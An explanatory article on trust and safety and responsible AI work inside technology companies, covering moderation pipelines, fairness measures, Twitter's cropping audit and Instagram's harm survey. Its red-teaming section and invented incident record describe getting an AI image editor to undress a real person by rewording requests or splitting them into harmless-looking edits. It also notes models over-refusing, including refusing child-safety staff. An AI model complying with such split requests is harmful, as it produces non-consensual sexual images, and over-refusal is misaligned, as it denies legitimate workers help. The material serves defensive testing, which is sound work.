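# Trust and safety and AI ethics work inside technology companies

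## Who does this work, and where did the jobs come from?

Trust and safety is the work of protecting people from abuse, fraud and harmful content on a company's products. It includes the rules about what users may do, the staff who enforce them and the software that helps them. Responsible AI, which many companies call AI ethics, is the effort to make AI systems fair, safe, private and explainable. Product inclusion means designing and testing products so that they work for people designers often leave out, such as disabled people and minorities.

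At a company that makes a photo app with an AI editing tool, trust and safety staff would worry about people misusing the app to share images of child abuse, post intimate pictures of a former partner, or sell nonexistent goods through fake accounts. Responsible AI staff would examine the model behind the editing tool, including whose pictures trained it and whether it lightens dark skin when a user asks for a "professional" portrait. A product inclusion team would check that a blind user can find the share button with a screen reader, and would test the camera on many skin tones before launch.

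These teams' concerns overlap. A tool that can digitally undress a person in a photograph is both a flaw in a model and a means of abuse, and a portrait filter that fails on dark skin concerns both responsible AI and product inclusion. Team names don't show which team is responsible for such cases. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, says companies' ethics teams have names that include both "Trust and Safety" and "Responsible AI".

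### From auction fraud to chatbots

Early online communities mostly governed themselves. A website owner might delete a comment or block a spammer, but almost no technology company had a dedicated team for this work before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. That history comes from the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), a membership body for the field. Online marketplaces had a stronger reason to organise this work, because their customers were sending money to strangers. In 1999 the auction site eBay announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" that offered escrow and customer support.

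Accounts differ on the origin of the name "trust and safety". *Advancing Trust & Safety* (Evans, 2025), a report for the children's rights charity 5Rights, credits three eBay employees with coining it in 2002. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) traces the phrase back to at least 1999. Rob Chesnut, one of the three employees, claimed only that eBay had the first internet department with that name, which is easier to reconcile with the earlier use.

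Accounts differ on why eBay wanted such a department. In *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, Guarna (2026) uses internal and public company documents to trace eBay's move from community self-policing to central control between 1995 and 2007. The founder, Pierre Omidyar, wanted users to watch over one another, while Meg Whitman wanted a marketplace regulated centrally by the company. Central control won as eBay grew from a startup into a public multinational, and Guarna argues that the language of user protection made it acceptable to a community used to governing itself. Other platforms then adopted eBay's methods. TSPA's history puts more weight on the growth of harms. The two accounts are compatible, since fraud was a real danger to both eBay's users and its business.

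The law also pushed companies in this direction. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service that moderated its forums, could be liable for a user's defamatory post. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which shields online services from most liability for what users post and lets them remove material. A 1998 copyright law required companies to set up formal procedures for complaints about infringing content. Lawyers handled much of this work, which helps explain why, as TSPA notes, some trust and safety teams grew out of the legal department and remain close to it.

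Social media expanded this work. By the mid-2010s, the biggest companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing it, according to *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026). A manager interviewed for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) remembered the execution videos that the Islamic State group released around 2014. When staff took down one copy, someone uploaded another. The manager said a thousand more people wouldn't have caught them all, so the team asked its engineers for a tool that would find every matching video and let staff remove them in bulk.

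In *Evaluating the Forces Shaping the Trust & Safety Industry*, Eissfeldt and Mukherjee (2023) identify 2016, the year of the Brexit referendum and a bitter US election, as the point when the influence of online conversation on politics became "painfully clear". Eissfeldt leads trust and safety at the Wikimedia Foundation, and Mukherjee heads safety research at Google. They say the public stopped being satisfied with accurate removals and began to expect reasons as well. In 2018, staff from several large platforms publicly described their moderation operations at a conference at Santa Clara University. TSPA's *About Us* traces the association, which launched in 2020, to that meeting. An academic journal followed in 2021 and a professional conference, TrustCon, in 2022.

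Safety leads at the video-meeting company Zoom, whom Evans quotes, wrote that trust and safety teams are "most often born in a crisis". When the pandemic multiplied Zoom's users, the company staffed its team with a program manager from marketing, a generalist lawyer, support analysts and engineers, most of whom had never done the work before. According to TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams*, other companies set up a team when they launch a product, or wait until they face complaints, press reports or pressure from advertisers and regulators.

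AI ethics work began among researchers and senior executives. At Microsoft, the subject gained momentum in 2016, when chief executive Satya Nadella spoke and wrote about it (Davenport, 2019). Eric Horvitz, then head of research and development, and Brad Smith, the company's president and chief legal officer, set up a committee called Aether to advise on AI and ethics. Davenport dates the committee to 2017, but the *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website dates it to 2016. Microsoft created a full-time post in AI policy and ethics in 2018 and an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. It says the office's purpose is to develop AI "in ways that warrant people's trust".

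By then other firms were doing much the same. Salesforce had an "architect" for ethical AI practice, and KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reported that nearly every well-known technology company had something similar. It also reported the complaint that such efforts were self-regulation under another name. In 2019 Google appointed an external advisory committee and dissolved it a week later, after protests over one member's views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants. Insiders told Axios, for *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019), that Google had not consulted many of its own experts when it chose the members. VentureBeat's *Are AI ethics teams doomed to be a facade?* attributes the spread of in-house teams to companies' knowledge that customers and regulators were watching.

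Companies that build chatbots needed both traditions. Evans lists OpenAI among the firms with trust and safety staff, alongside dating apps and games companies. A chatbot user may ask for something harmful, but the company's own model writes it, whereas on a social network users write the harmful posts and the company decides whether they stay up. The right response might be to ban the user, retrain the model, or both, so people who know how abusers behave have to work with people who know how the model behaves. Blackwell also notes that outsourcing firms such as Accenture, Cognizant and TaskUs supply both moderators and the workers who label data to train AI models.

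### Who does what

Suppose fraudsters start selling fake concert tickets through the photo app. In a large company, the response would involve many of the jobs listed in TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles*. Policy staff decide which sales to forbid and write the rule, typically as a short public version and a much more detailed one for moderators. Operations staff run the queues in which reviewers apply the rule. They also train the reviewers, check their decisions and manage any outside vendor. Engineers build the button for reporting a seller and the model that searches for similar posts. Data scientists estimate how many bad posts still get through.

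Investigators look for the network behind individual posts. If the police ask for account records, a law enforcement response team checks that the request is valid, with advice from lawyers. User-experience staff write the warnings that buyers see. A product manager may be responsible for the whole anti-fraud strategy. In a small company, one person may do several of these jobs.

Jobs in responsible AI are less settled. Aether drew people from AI research, ethics, law and policy across Microsoft to recommend policies and practices, and many of them presumably did this alongside another job. Companies have also built toolkits that measure whether an algorithm treats groups fairly, and have run seminars for engineers. Ethics specialists often advise product teams that someone else leads.

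Contractors do most of the human reviewing, typically for outsourcing firms in lower-wage countries. Blackwell describes a job in which each person reviews hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each decision and policies that change often. Evans separates these moderators from a much smaller group of headquarters staff, who write the policies, rule on the hard cases and advise on new products. Moderators have very little say in a company's safety strategy, which headquarters staff can shape. Moderators can move into headquarters jobs. Of the 47 people whom Shulruff and Menking interviewed, 13 had once been content moderators, and most of the 47 were or had been managers or directors. But they recruited partly through personal referrals, and nearly three-quarters of their interviewees lived in North America, so the figure is weak evidence about the prospects of a contractor in Manila or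 Nairobi.

### Where the teams sit

A trust and safety team may belong to the product, legal, operations or information security department, according to TSPA's *Reading Between the Reporting Lines*. Companies also choose whether to centralise the work, as TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* explains. A centralised company puts everyone in one team under one head, which keeps rules consistent across its products and lets one executive speak for users at senior meetings. But other departments may come to see the team as a cost and an obstacle, and stop inviting it to discussions of new products.

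In a dispersed company, safety staff work within each business unit, so they hear about new features while designers can still change them. But they report to a manager whose targets may be growth and profit, and two of the company's products can end up with contradictory rules. Most large technology companies have chosen the centralised model, though some that run several very large services use a hybrid.

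The head of a central team usually reports to the chief executive, the chief operating officer or the chief legal officer. TSPA sees reporting to the chief executive as a sign that safety is a priority. Under the chief operating officer, safety may give way when it conflicts with revenue. Under the chief legal officer, the team may concentrate on compliance and have less influence on new products. Evans also sees a conflict between the two roles, because a safety team has to find and record risks, and those records can increase the exposure to lawsuits that a chief legal officer has to limit.

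Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who disclosed internal documents in 2021, said that at Twitter the people who defined harmful content and the people who dealt with officials reported to the chief executive separately. At Facebook, she said, both groups answered to the same person, who had to keep politicians happy while also deciding what counted as harmful. This evidence comes from the judgement of practitioners and a whistleblower, not from a comparison of results under different reporting lines. The mechanism is still plausible. Evans, who favours reporting directly to the chief executive, concedes that this isn't enough by itself. The team would also need a written mandate and the power to delay a launch.

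### How many people?

TSPA says there are more than 100,000 trust and safety professionals worldwide. It defines the work broadly, including moderators, policy writers, fraud specialists, toolmakers, analysts and legal compliance staff, and it also mentions volunteers. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has reported 40,000 people in "safety and security", a figure cited by Blackwell that covers far more than moderation. Meta has separately said it has about 15,000 moderators, and TikTok says more than 40,000 people work on moderation there, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What is content moderation?* (2024). Amazon reported over 15,000 people working against counterfeits, fraud and other abuse in 2022.

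The totals for Meta, TikTok and Amazon add up to about 95,000. They date from different years and count different things, but they leave almost no one in TSPA's figure for Google, Microsoft and every other service. TSPA's figure therefore seems to be a minimum, or else it omits many contractors. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism thinks that moderators alone may number in the hundreds of thousands. These figures also don't seem to include people who test models for bias or design for disabled users, unless their employer classes them as safety staff.

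Uncertainty about contractors also contributes to a disagreement over who the typical worker is. Evans writes that moderators are the largest group in the field, while Shulruff and Menking write that most trust and safety professionals are not moderators. Both could be right, since the largest group need not be a majority, and Meta's figures would fit that pattern. Shulruff and Menking also use "professional" for people employed by technology companies, which can leave out staff at an outsourcing firm.

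### A profession without a licence

Nobody needs a degree, a course or a licence to work in trust and safety. Shulruff and Menking say it therefore arguably doesn't yet qualify as a profession, although the association, the specialist glossaries and new university courses have blurred the boundary. TSPA ran what it describes as the first broad, global pay survey of the field in 2024, and an international standard adopted the term "trust and safety" in 2025. There is still no agreement even on how long a new moderator should work under supervision before deciding alone what to remove.

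Evans wants the field to become a full profession, with training requirements and a code of practice that puts the public's interest first, because its workers face a conflict of interest. Their job is to protect users, but they must also serve the company's interests as its executives define them, and they may hold shares in it. Accountants face a similar conflict when they audit the clients who pay them, but professional rules give them grounds to refuse an improper request. A trust and safety manager who refuses one can cite only an employment contract.

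Formal entry requirements could narrow the range of backgrounds in the field. People have come to it from social work, law, policing, computer science and journalism, and Shulruff and Menking found that staff value this mixture because it helps them foresee how a rule might go wrong. One of their interviewees expected the field to become more formal and therefore less flexible. Citron and Waldman see a version of this already happening, as companies cut safety jobs and the remaining work shifts towards compliance paperwork.

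It is also unclear whether the staff mainly protect users or their companies. Shulruff and Menking report that their interviewees' most common motive, by a wide margin, was to protect users. They acknowledge that an earlier study by Denyer Willis, with 64 interviews, concluded that trust and safety staff mainly protect their companies. People's sincere reasons for taking a job may not match what the job does, so the newer interviews don't refute the older finding. A code of practice could require staff to put users first, but someone would have to enforce it. A code that bound only TSPA's members, who number a little over 2,000, would cover about one worker in fifty, by the association's own estimate of the size of the field.

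## How do teams find abuse and unfairness?

To find abuse on a large platform, teams usually write a rule, use software to search for posts that may break it, and have people check some of the results. The company then acts against the post or the account, and the user can appeal. Teams need a different method to find unfairness, because a single decision rarely reveals it. A photo app's portrait filter might fail on one dark-skinned person because of bad lighting, so teams have to compare results across many people to learn whether it fails more often on dark skin.

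### From a rule to an appeal

The fake concert tickets on the photo app show why the written rule has to be detailed. A reviewer can't tell from a ban on "scams" what to do about a fan who resells one real ticket at twice its price, or a seller who asks buyers to pay outside the app. The moderators' version of the rule has to settle such cases in advance, so rulebooks can become large. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests of a moderation system with three levels of categories, the most detailed of which has 94.

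Software then searches for posts that may break the rule. Once staff identify an image as abusive, they can store a hash, a short code computed from the image, and the software can find later copies by comparing codes. Companies share hashes of the worst material. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which passes hashes between companies, had more than 2.3 million in its database in early 2024, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026).

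New material has no stored hash, so companies also use classifiers. A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples and scores each new post for how likely it is to break a rule. The team chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags every post that scores above it. Raising the threshold usually improves precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rule, but it lowers recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags.

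A language model can apply a written policy directly. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical setup where engineers put an instruction, the policy and the post into one prompt, and the model returns a verdict with a probability. Staff can then change the policy by editing its text, without waiting for people to label thousands of new examples. The model still needs the rules that apply to the post. In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified 67.6% of cases correctly without extra guidance and 90.4% when the software retrieved the rules most relevant to each post.

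Teams can also use the model's probability to decide which posts a person should review. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) weighs the cost of a wrong decision against the cost of a human review. Suppose a mistake costs $10 and a review costs 40 cents. If reviewers are always right, a review is worth paying for whenever the model has more than a 4% chance of being wrong. A company can work out the cost of a review from wages, but it has to make a moral judgement about how bad it is to miss a threat to a child.

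If the reviewer confirms a violation, the company can remove the post, show it to fewer people, warn the user, or suspend the account temporarily or permanently. Removing one fake ticket advert achieves little if the seller can post another, so fraud teams often act against accounts. Meta (2026) reported in December that, working with law enforcement, it had removed over 1.8 million accounts in three months for suspected "sextortion" (blackmail with sexual images). The total doesn't show how many of those accounts belonged to innocent people, or how many blackmailers the company missed.

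An appeal gives the user a second decision, ideally from someone who didn't make the first. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who lost Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake often found that AI also handled their appeal. Meta, which has been replacing human reviewers with AI, says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises Guardian interviews with employees who dispute Meta's account. They said the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users find wrongful removals harder to reverse. Both accounts could be true, because the systems could make fewer mistakes on average but more in some languages.

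### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose users publish 100 million posts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 900 harmful posts and about 100,000 harmless ones, so under 1% of its flags are right. If each reviewer can check 400 posts a day, the team needs about 253 reviewers on duty every day to check all the flagged posts. Each reviewer would see three or four harmful posts in a shift.

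If the company removed every flagged post without checking, it would delete about 110 harmless posts for each harmful one. Human review reduces these errors, but if reviewers wrongly confirmed just 1% of the false flags, they would still remove about 1,000 harmless posts a day, more than the 900 harmful ones.

Catching every harmful post would barely change the workload, because it would add only 100 correct flags. Wrongly flagging fewer harmless posts would have a much larger effect. If only 0.01% of harmless posts were flagged, the team would face about 10,000 false flags and need 28 reviewers. Harmful posts are so rare that false flags outnumber correct ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

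The problem persists when harm is more common. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest considered a case where 0.1% of views go to forbidden content, a hundred times the rate in the example above. They calculated that a false-positive rate of 0.1% would still make about half of all detections wrong.

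For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected a full day of public posts on Twitter (now X), 375 million tweets from 21 September 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. Trained native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000. About 0.29% were hateful. No classifier had both high precision and high recall at any threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could find most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones. Newer models may do better, but even the human labellers agreed only moderately about what counted as hate speech.

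The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% with the highest scores, so reviewers who started at the top would find hate far more often than reviewers who picked tweets at random. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a team that prioritized tweets with high scores and many early reactions. With Twitter's reported staffing, the team prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. These are estimates from a simulation, but they suggest that staffing limited enforcement as much as the technology did.

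Twitter's actual enforcement was less effective. Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, and users may have deleted some of those themselves. Hateful tweets were barely more likely to disappear than comparable harmless ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely to. This suggests Twitter could enforce a rule when it made doing so a priority, although scams may also be easier to recognise.

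A company can also be right about most of what it flags and still miss most of the harm. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that about 84% of the posts labelled by the moderation service of Bluesky, a social network, were harmful. But in a random sample of posts, the service had labelled only about 22% of the harmful ones. The share of labels that were correct varied by rule, from 94% for nudity to 51% for rudeness.

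Teams need a way to count the abuse they miss. User reports aren't enough, because many people don't report what they see and some go looking for forbidden material. Pinterest instead measures prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. Each day its software draws a random sample that favours widely seen and risky items, then corrects for this by giving an item with ten times the usual chance of selection a tenth of the weight. A language model labels the sample. Dobi and colleagues say this is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much.

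The labelling also has a base-rate problem. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, and the model catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, the measured prevalence will be about 0.19%. Staff can work backwards to the true figure if they know the two error rates, which they learn by comparing the model's labels with human ones.

### How language models help both sides

Language models help abusers and safety teams in many of the same ways. Kelley and colleagues held five workshops between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 experts on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. A romance scammer who once wrote to a few people could now supervise chatbots that write to many. Propagandists could publish in languages they don't speak, and people without technical skills could make fake sexual images of classmates or teachers.

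Image generators also weaken hash matching, since a newly generated picture matches nothing in the database. One child-safety expert described seeing new, nearly photorealistic images of a victim who had been abused years earlier and was now an adult. Another said reports had sometimes risen by a couple of hundred per cent in a year while resources did not grow.

The experts hoped that defenders could use models to interpret coded language and cover languages for which companies have few moderators. Models could also spare reviewers from seeing the worst images, or help investigators group photographs of the same child. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes further uses, including writing artificial examples to train other classifiers, summarising evidence for reviewers and drafting explanations for users. Checking every post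 with a large model is often too slow and expensive, so companies tend to use smaller models for the obvious cases and the large one for ambiguous posts.

Kath and colleagues cite research in which some models labelled too few posts as abusive, while others, trained to be cautious, labelled too many. Automation can also take away easy cases, which one expert on harassment said train new moderators and give teams occasions to discuss their rules.

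The experts' expectations differed by field. Child-safety specialists feared that generated images would overwhelm a system built on hashes. Scam specialists expected an arms race in which neither side gains a lasting lead, and election specialists thought older problems would matter more than AI. These are opinions from small groups who met at Google's offices, mostly with Google researchers, and models have improved greatly since. But one disadvantage they described doesn't depend on model quality. If a commercial model refuses every request that mentions children, it refuses child-safety staff too, while abusers can switch to a downloadable model and remove its safeguards.

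### Testing a system for unfairness

Responsible AI staff test for unfairness by comparing a system's decisions across groups. For example, a company might use an AI system to screen 1,000 job applicants from each of two groups, with 500 qualified applicants in each group. The system might accept 450 qualified and 50 unqualified people from group A, and 350 qualified and 75 unqualified people from group B.

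| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted people ÷ all applicants | 50% | 42.5% |
| False rejection rate | Rejected qualified people ÷ all qualified people | 10% | 30% |
| False acceptance rate | Accepted unqualified people ÷ all unqualified people | 10% | 15% |
| Precision | Accepted qualified people ÷ all accepted people | 90% | 82% |

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidance, is looser. Under it, a group's acceptance rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 42.5 to 50, or 0.85, so the system passes the four-fifths rule. But it fails another measure, equal opportunity, which requires that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group. The system rejects qualified people in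 group B three times as often as those in group A.

The ratio is as high as it is partly because the system accepted more unqualified people from group B than from group A. If it had accepted 50 from each group, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. The company could reach perfect demographic parity by accepting 75 more unqualified people from group B, without helping any of the 150 qualified people the system rejected.

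Fairness measures can conflict, so a system may pass one and fail another. Suppose that only 250 of group B's applicants are qualified, and that the system now accepts 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in both groups. Its error rates are equal, but it accepts 500 people from group A and 300 from group B, a ratio of 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters for the product and who counts as qualified. If biased managers judge who is qualified, the error rates will conceal their bias.

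Software can calculate these measures in seconds, but it can't make those decisions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of company practice and found that toolkits and guidelines had spread, but companies still lacked versions suited to particular products and to the way their staff build them.

### Twitter's audit of its cropping tool

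Twitter's 2021 fairness audit of its image-cropping model shows how much a measure can reveal, and why staff may decide that it isn't enough. Twitter began using the model in 2018 to choose which part of a picture to show in a preview. The model learned from records of where people look in photographs. It scored each part of an image, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point.

In autumn 2020, users posted examples in which Twitter's image-cropping tool chose white faces over Black ones. Twitter said in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it had tested the tool for bias before launch but should have published its method. One user ran a separate experiment with 92 pairs of faces, few enough that chance alone could easily move the result by ten percentage points in either direction.

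Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, three Twitter employees, then ran a much larger test, which they describe in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They divided photographs of celebrities into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pairing of groups, they drew one photograph at random from each group, placed the two side by side and recorded which person the model chose. They did this 10,000 times per pairing, which reduced the margin of error to about one percentage point. A model that satisfied demographic parity would choose each group in a pairing half the time.

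Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported a difference from parity of 8% in favour of women over men and 4% in favour of white people over Black people. White women had a 7% advantage over Black women, and white men had a 2% advantage over Black men. A 4% difference means that the model chose the white person about 54% of the time and the Black person about 46%, a ratio of about 0.85. That would pass the four-fifths rule if the rule were applied to photographs. The ratio of men to women, about 0.72, would fail.

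Users had also complained that the tool cropped pictures to women's bodies. Yee and colleagues examined 100 images of each gender and found that the tool cropped away from the head in no more than three per gender, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. They pointed out that a woman whose head is missing from a preview may still find it demeaning, whatever caused the crop.

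The cause of the racial gap was less clear. When the team scored each photograph separately, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. Many of the photographs had dark backgrounds, so the model may have favoured light skin because it stood out. The user's experiment with white backgrounds had found a preference for Black faces, which fits this explanation, but Yee and colleagues called the explanation speculative. They were more confident that the design was flawed. The tool always chose the single highest score, so a tiny difference between two faces could exclude the same person every time someone posted the picture.

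The team considered several fixes, such as choosing at random among the high-scoring points or letting users pick one. But even a tool with perfect parity would determine how people appeared in their own posts, and it couldn't take a picture's meaning into account. Twitter concluded that cropping was "a decision best made by people". It tested full-size previews of standard photographs in March 2021 and gave them to all users in May.

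The audit was limited because its celebrities came mostly from Western countries, its racial categories came from the US census, and it didn't examine whether the eye-tracking records were biased. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an outside study, also found racial and gender biases when it tested cropping tools from Twitter, Google and Apple. The audit wasn't the only reason for the change, since Twitter had promised in October 2020, after the public complaints, to rely less on the tool.

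### Red teaming

An audit measures how often a problem occurs once someone has thought to look for it. In red teaming, testers look for problems the designers didn't foresee by trying to make a product fail or cause harm. They choose a harm, consider who might want to cause it, and try to cause it themselves. When an attempt works, they record it and rate how serious it is. After engineers change the product, the testers try variations of the attack, in case the fix blocked only the original one.

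On the photo app, testers might ask the AI editing tool to undress a person in a picture. If it refused, they might reword the request, switch to another language, or split the edit into steps that each look harmless. They would also need to test the rest of the product, because a user might be able to get the same result by combining two other features.

Test attacks can prove that a product has a weakness but not that it is safe, because a more skilful attacker might succeed where the testers failed. Success rates are hard to compare, since they depend on who the testers are and how long they try. People who know how abusers talk will think of attacks that engineers won't. Kath and colleagues describe using language models to generate attacks continuously, which covers many more variations than people can, though the attacks may not include new kinds of abuse.

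Red teaming can distress the people who do it. One child-safety expert in Kelley and colleagues' study said that a tester has to think like an abuser and then look at what the model produces. Unlike content moderators, who see what abusers have made, red teamers also have to imagine abusive material and ask the model for it.

### Testing products with people whom designers overlook

Product inclusion tests look for failures that affect users who aren't trying to misuse the product. Yee and colleagues recount a well-documented case involving camera film. Kodak set its standards for exposing colour film with "Shirley cards", reference photographs of white women. Film that looked right by that standard left darker-skinned people underexposed, so their faces didn't show up clearly. Kodak had tested its film on too narrow a range of people.

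Yee and colleagues cite research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that widely used commercial face-analysis systems were much less accurate for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men. An overall score can hide such a gap. If a camera fails on 1% of 900 light-skinned people and 20% of 100 dark-skinned people, its overall failure rate is only 2.9%. Testers need to report results separately for each group and include enough people in each to make those results meaningful. They also need to examine combinations such as skin tone and gender, because the worst failures may affect people who belong to two groups.

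To test the photo app's camera, a team could photograph people with many skin tones in the same places, including dim rooms and bright sunlight, and compare how much detail is visible in each face. It should also ask those people whether the colours look right, because a technical standard may repeat Kodak's error. To test the share button, the team could watch blind users try to find it with a screen reader, because software can confirm that the button has a label but not that these users will understand it.

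Yee and colleagues recommended this kind of research with people from marginalised groups before Twitter chose a replacement for its cropping tool. Deng and colleagues found that companies have begun to involve users and outside experts more often but still struggle to make their participation meaningful.

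## How is a harm recorded inside a company?

When a red teamer gets past a safeguard, or a blind tester can't find the share button, the finding is of little use until someone writes it down. Trust and safety teams write incident records, which describe what harm occurred or nearly occurred, to whom, how severe it was, and what the company did. Responsible AI teams also document models and data before anything goes wrong, so that colleagues can see what a system is for and whom it might fail.

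### What a usable record contains

In the invented entry below, a user of the photo app gets around the AI editing tool's ban on undressing people.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Event | On 3 March a user turned a clothed photograph of a colleague into a nude image by splitting the request into three edits. |
| Evidence | The colleague's complaint and the edit log. Testers got the same result in 4 of 20 attempts, using computer-generated portraits of adults. The image is in restricted storage. |
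| People affected | One adult woman. There may be others. |
| Severity | 8 out of 10: a sexual image of a real person, made without her consent. |
| Reach | The user sent the image to 14 people. Another 31 accounts made the same sequence of edits in the past month, and staff haven't yet checked the results. |
| Cause | The safety filter checks each edit by itself and never checks the finished picture. |
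| Owner | The lead engineer for image editing, by name. |
| Deadline | Switch off clothing edits today. Release a new filter by 17 March. |
| Decision and reasons | Keep clothing edits off for everyone until the new filter works. Staff considered a warning message and rejected it, because it wouldn't stop someone who meant to do harm. |

Severity and reach need separate lines because the number of people a harm affects doesn't show how serious it is. Staff should also separate what they know from what they suspect. Here they have confirmed the cause, but they don't know what the other 31 accounts produced. The reasons for the decision become useful months later, when a new product manager wants to bring back clothing edits and needs to know why the company removed them.

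The same fields can record unfairness, but the event is usually a pattern and the evidence is a comparison between groups, as in Twitter's test of its cropping tool.

People outside a company can rarely identify what caused a harm. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used a public database of 1,256 AI incidents, compiled mostly from news stories. They note that analyses tend to describe the harm and neglect the design decisions behind it. To infer those decisions, they surveyed 197 developers about how AI should behave in particular tasks, and attributed about three-quarters of the mismatches with workers' needs to developers' preferences. But those developers hadn't necessarily built the systems that failed. A company's own record can identify the decision that caused the harm if someone writes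 it down while people still remember it.

### What each kind of count leaves out

Incident records describe individual cases in detail, but they can't show how common a harm is, because they include only cases that someone noticed and reported. If entries rise from 20 to 40 a month, abuse may have doubled, or the company may have made its reporting button easier to find.

A near miss is a failure that hurt nobody, such as a weakness that a tester finds the day before launch. Recording it lets engineers fix the weakness before it hurts someone. But staff have less reason to report near misses because nobody is complaining, and they can only guess how much harm would have followed.

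Prevalence estimates, like Pinterest's, include abuse that nobody reported but exclude anything the rules allow. They also give every view the same weight, so if 50 strangers each post a cruel comment about one girl and only she reads them, the comments add 50 views to a total that may be in the billions.

A user survey can cover experiences in which no one broke a rule. Its results depend on people's memories and on who agrees to answer, and it misses anyone who has left the platform. Anonymous answers also don't show staff which post or account was responsible.

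### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar led the engineering teams that protected Facebook's users from 2009 to 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, after his teenage daughter and her friends repeatedly received unwanted sexual advances on social media. In *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, by the Japanese newsroom Tansa, he said that when staff proposed goals based on the harm people experienced, the goals disappeared during review by senior executives. Since Meta's managers based their decisions on data, he concluded that they needed a careful study of that harm.

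The study was the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey. It reached almost 240,000 Instagram users, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. Internal slides from Meta (2024), made public as a court exhibit, describe the design. Between 27 June and 8 July 2021, researchers asked a random sample of users about 22 possible problems, ranging from unwanted sexual advances to too many adverts. Each person answered questions about five of the 22, chosen at random, and said whether the problem had happened in the last seven days, longer ago or never. Those who reported a recent problem then answered questions about where it happened, how they felt and what they did.

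The researchers also compared people using the normal version of Instagram with a "holdout" group, meaning users from whom a company withholds recent changes. People on the normal version were less likely to have seen disturbing violence or had trouble posting, but more likely to worry about privacy. Unlike a survey of one group, a comparison like this can suggest whether a team's work has made a difference.

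In the previous week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of their five problems. The 22 problems included adverts and app crashes, so this figure doesn't measure abuse, and the answers about particular harms are more informative. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Béjar, 2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, reported that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances within seven days. Claims Journal (2026) reported from a legal deposition that about 8% of that age group had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. The slides also show that 27.4% of girls aged 13 to 15 had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, compared with 14.6% of boys.

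Some early figures were too high. In October 2021, Béjar emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives a figure of 24.4% for unwanted advances, which the research team later revised to 13%. His email also said that 21.8% of users aged 13 to 15 had been targets of bullying in the past week. That figure was probably too high as well, since Meta's slides listed 14.4% for boys and 8.6% for girls.

Béjar's email also said that about 51% of users had a bad experience each week, 1% of those people reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience, 51 would report it, and one would get the content removed. The 51% is probably the survey's overall figure, which would include problems like app crashes that users wouldn't report to moderators, so some of the gap between bad experiences and reports is harmless. But a company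 that relied on user reports would still miss most of what its users disliked.

Béjar complained that whenever someone raised such harms, Meta answered with its prevalence figures, which used a much narrower definition. A low prevalence figure can be accurate even when a large share of users have bad experiences. Suppose one in every 2,000 views (0.05%) is of a bullying post, and each user sees 1,000 posts a week. If the bullying posts are scattered at random, about 39% of users will see at least one in a given week.

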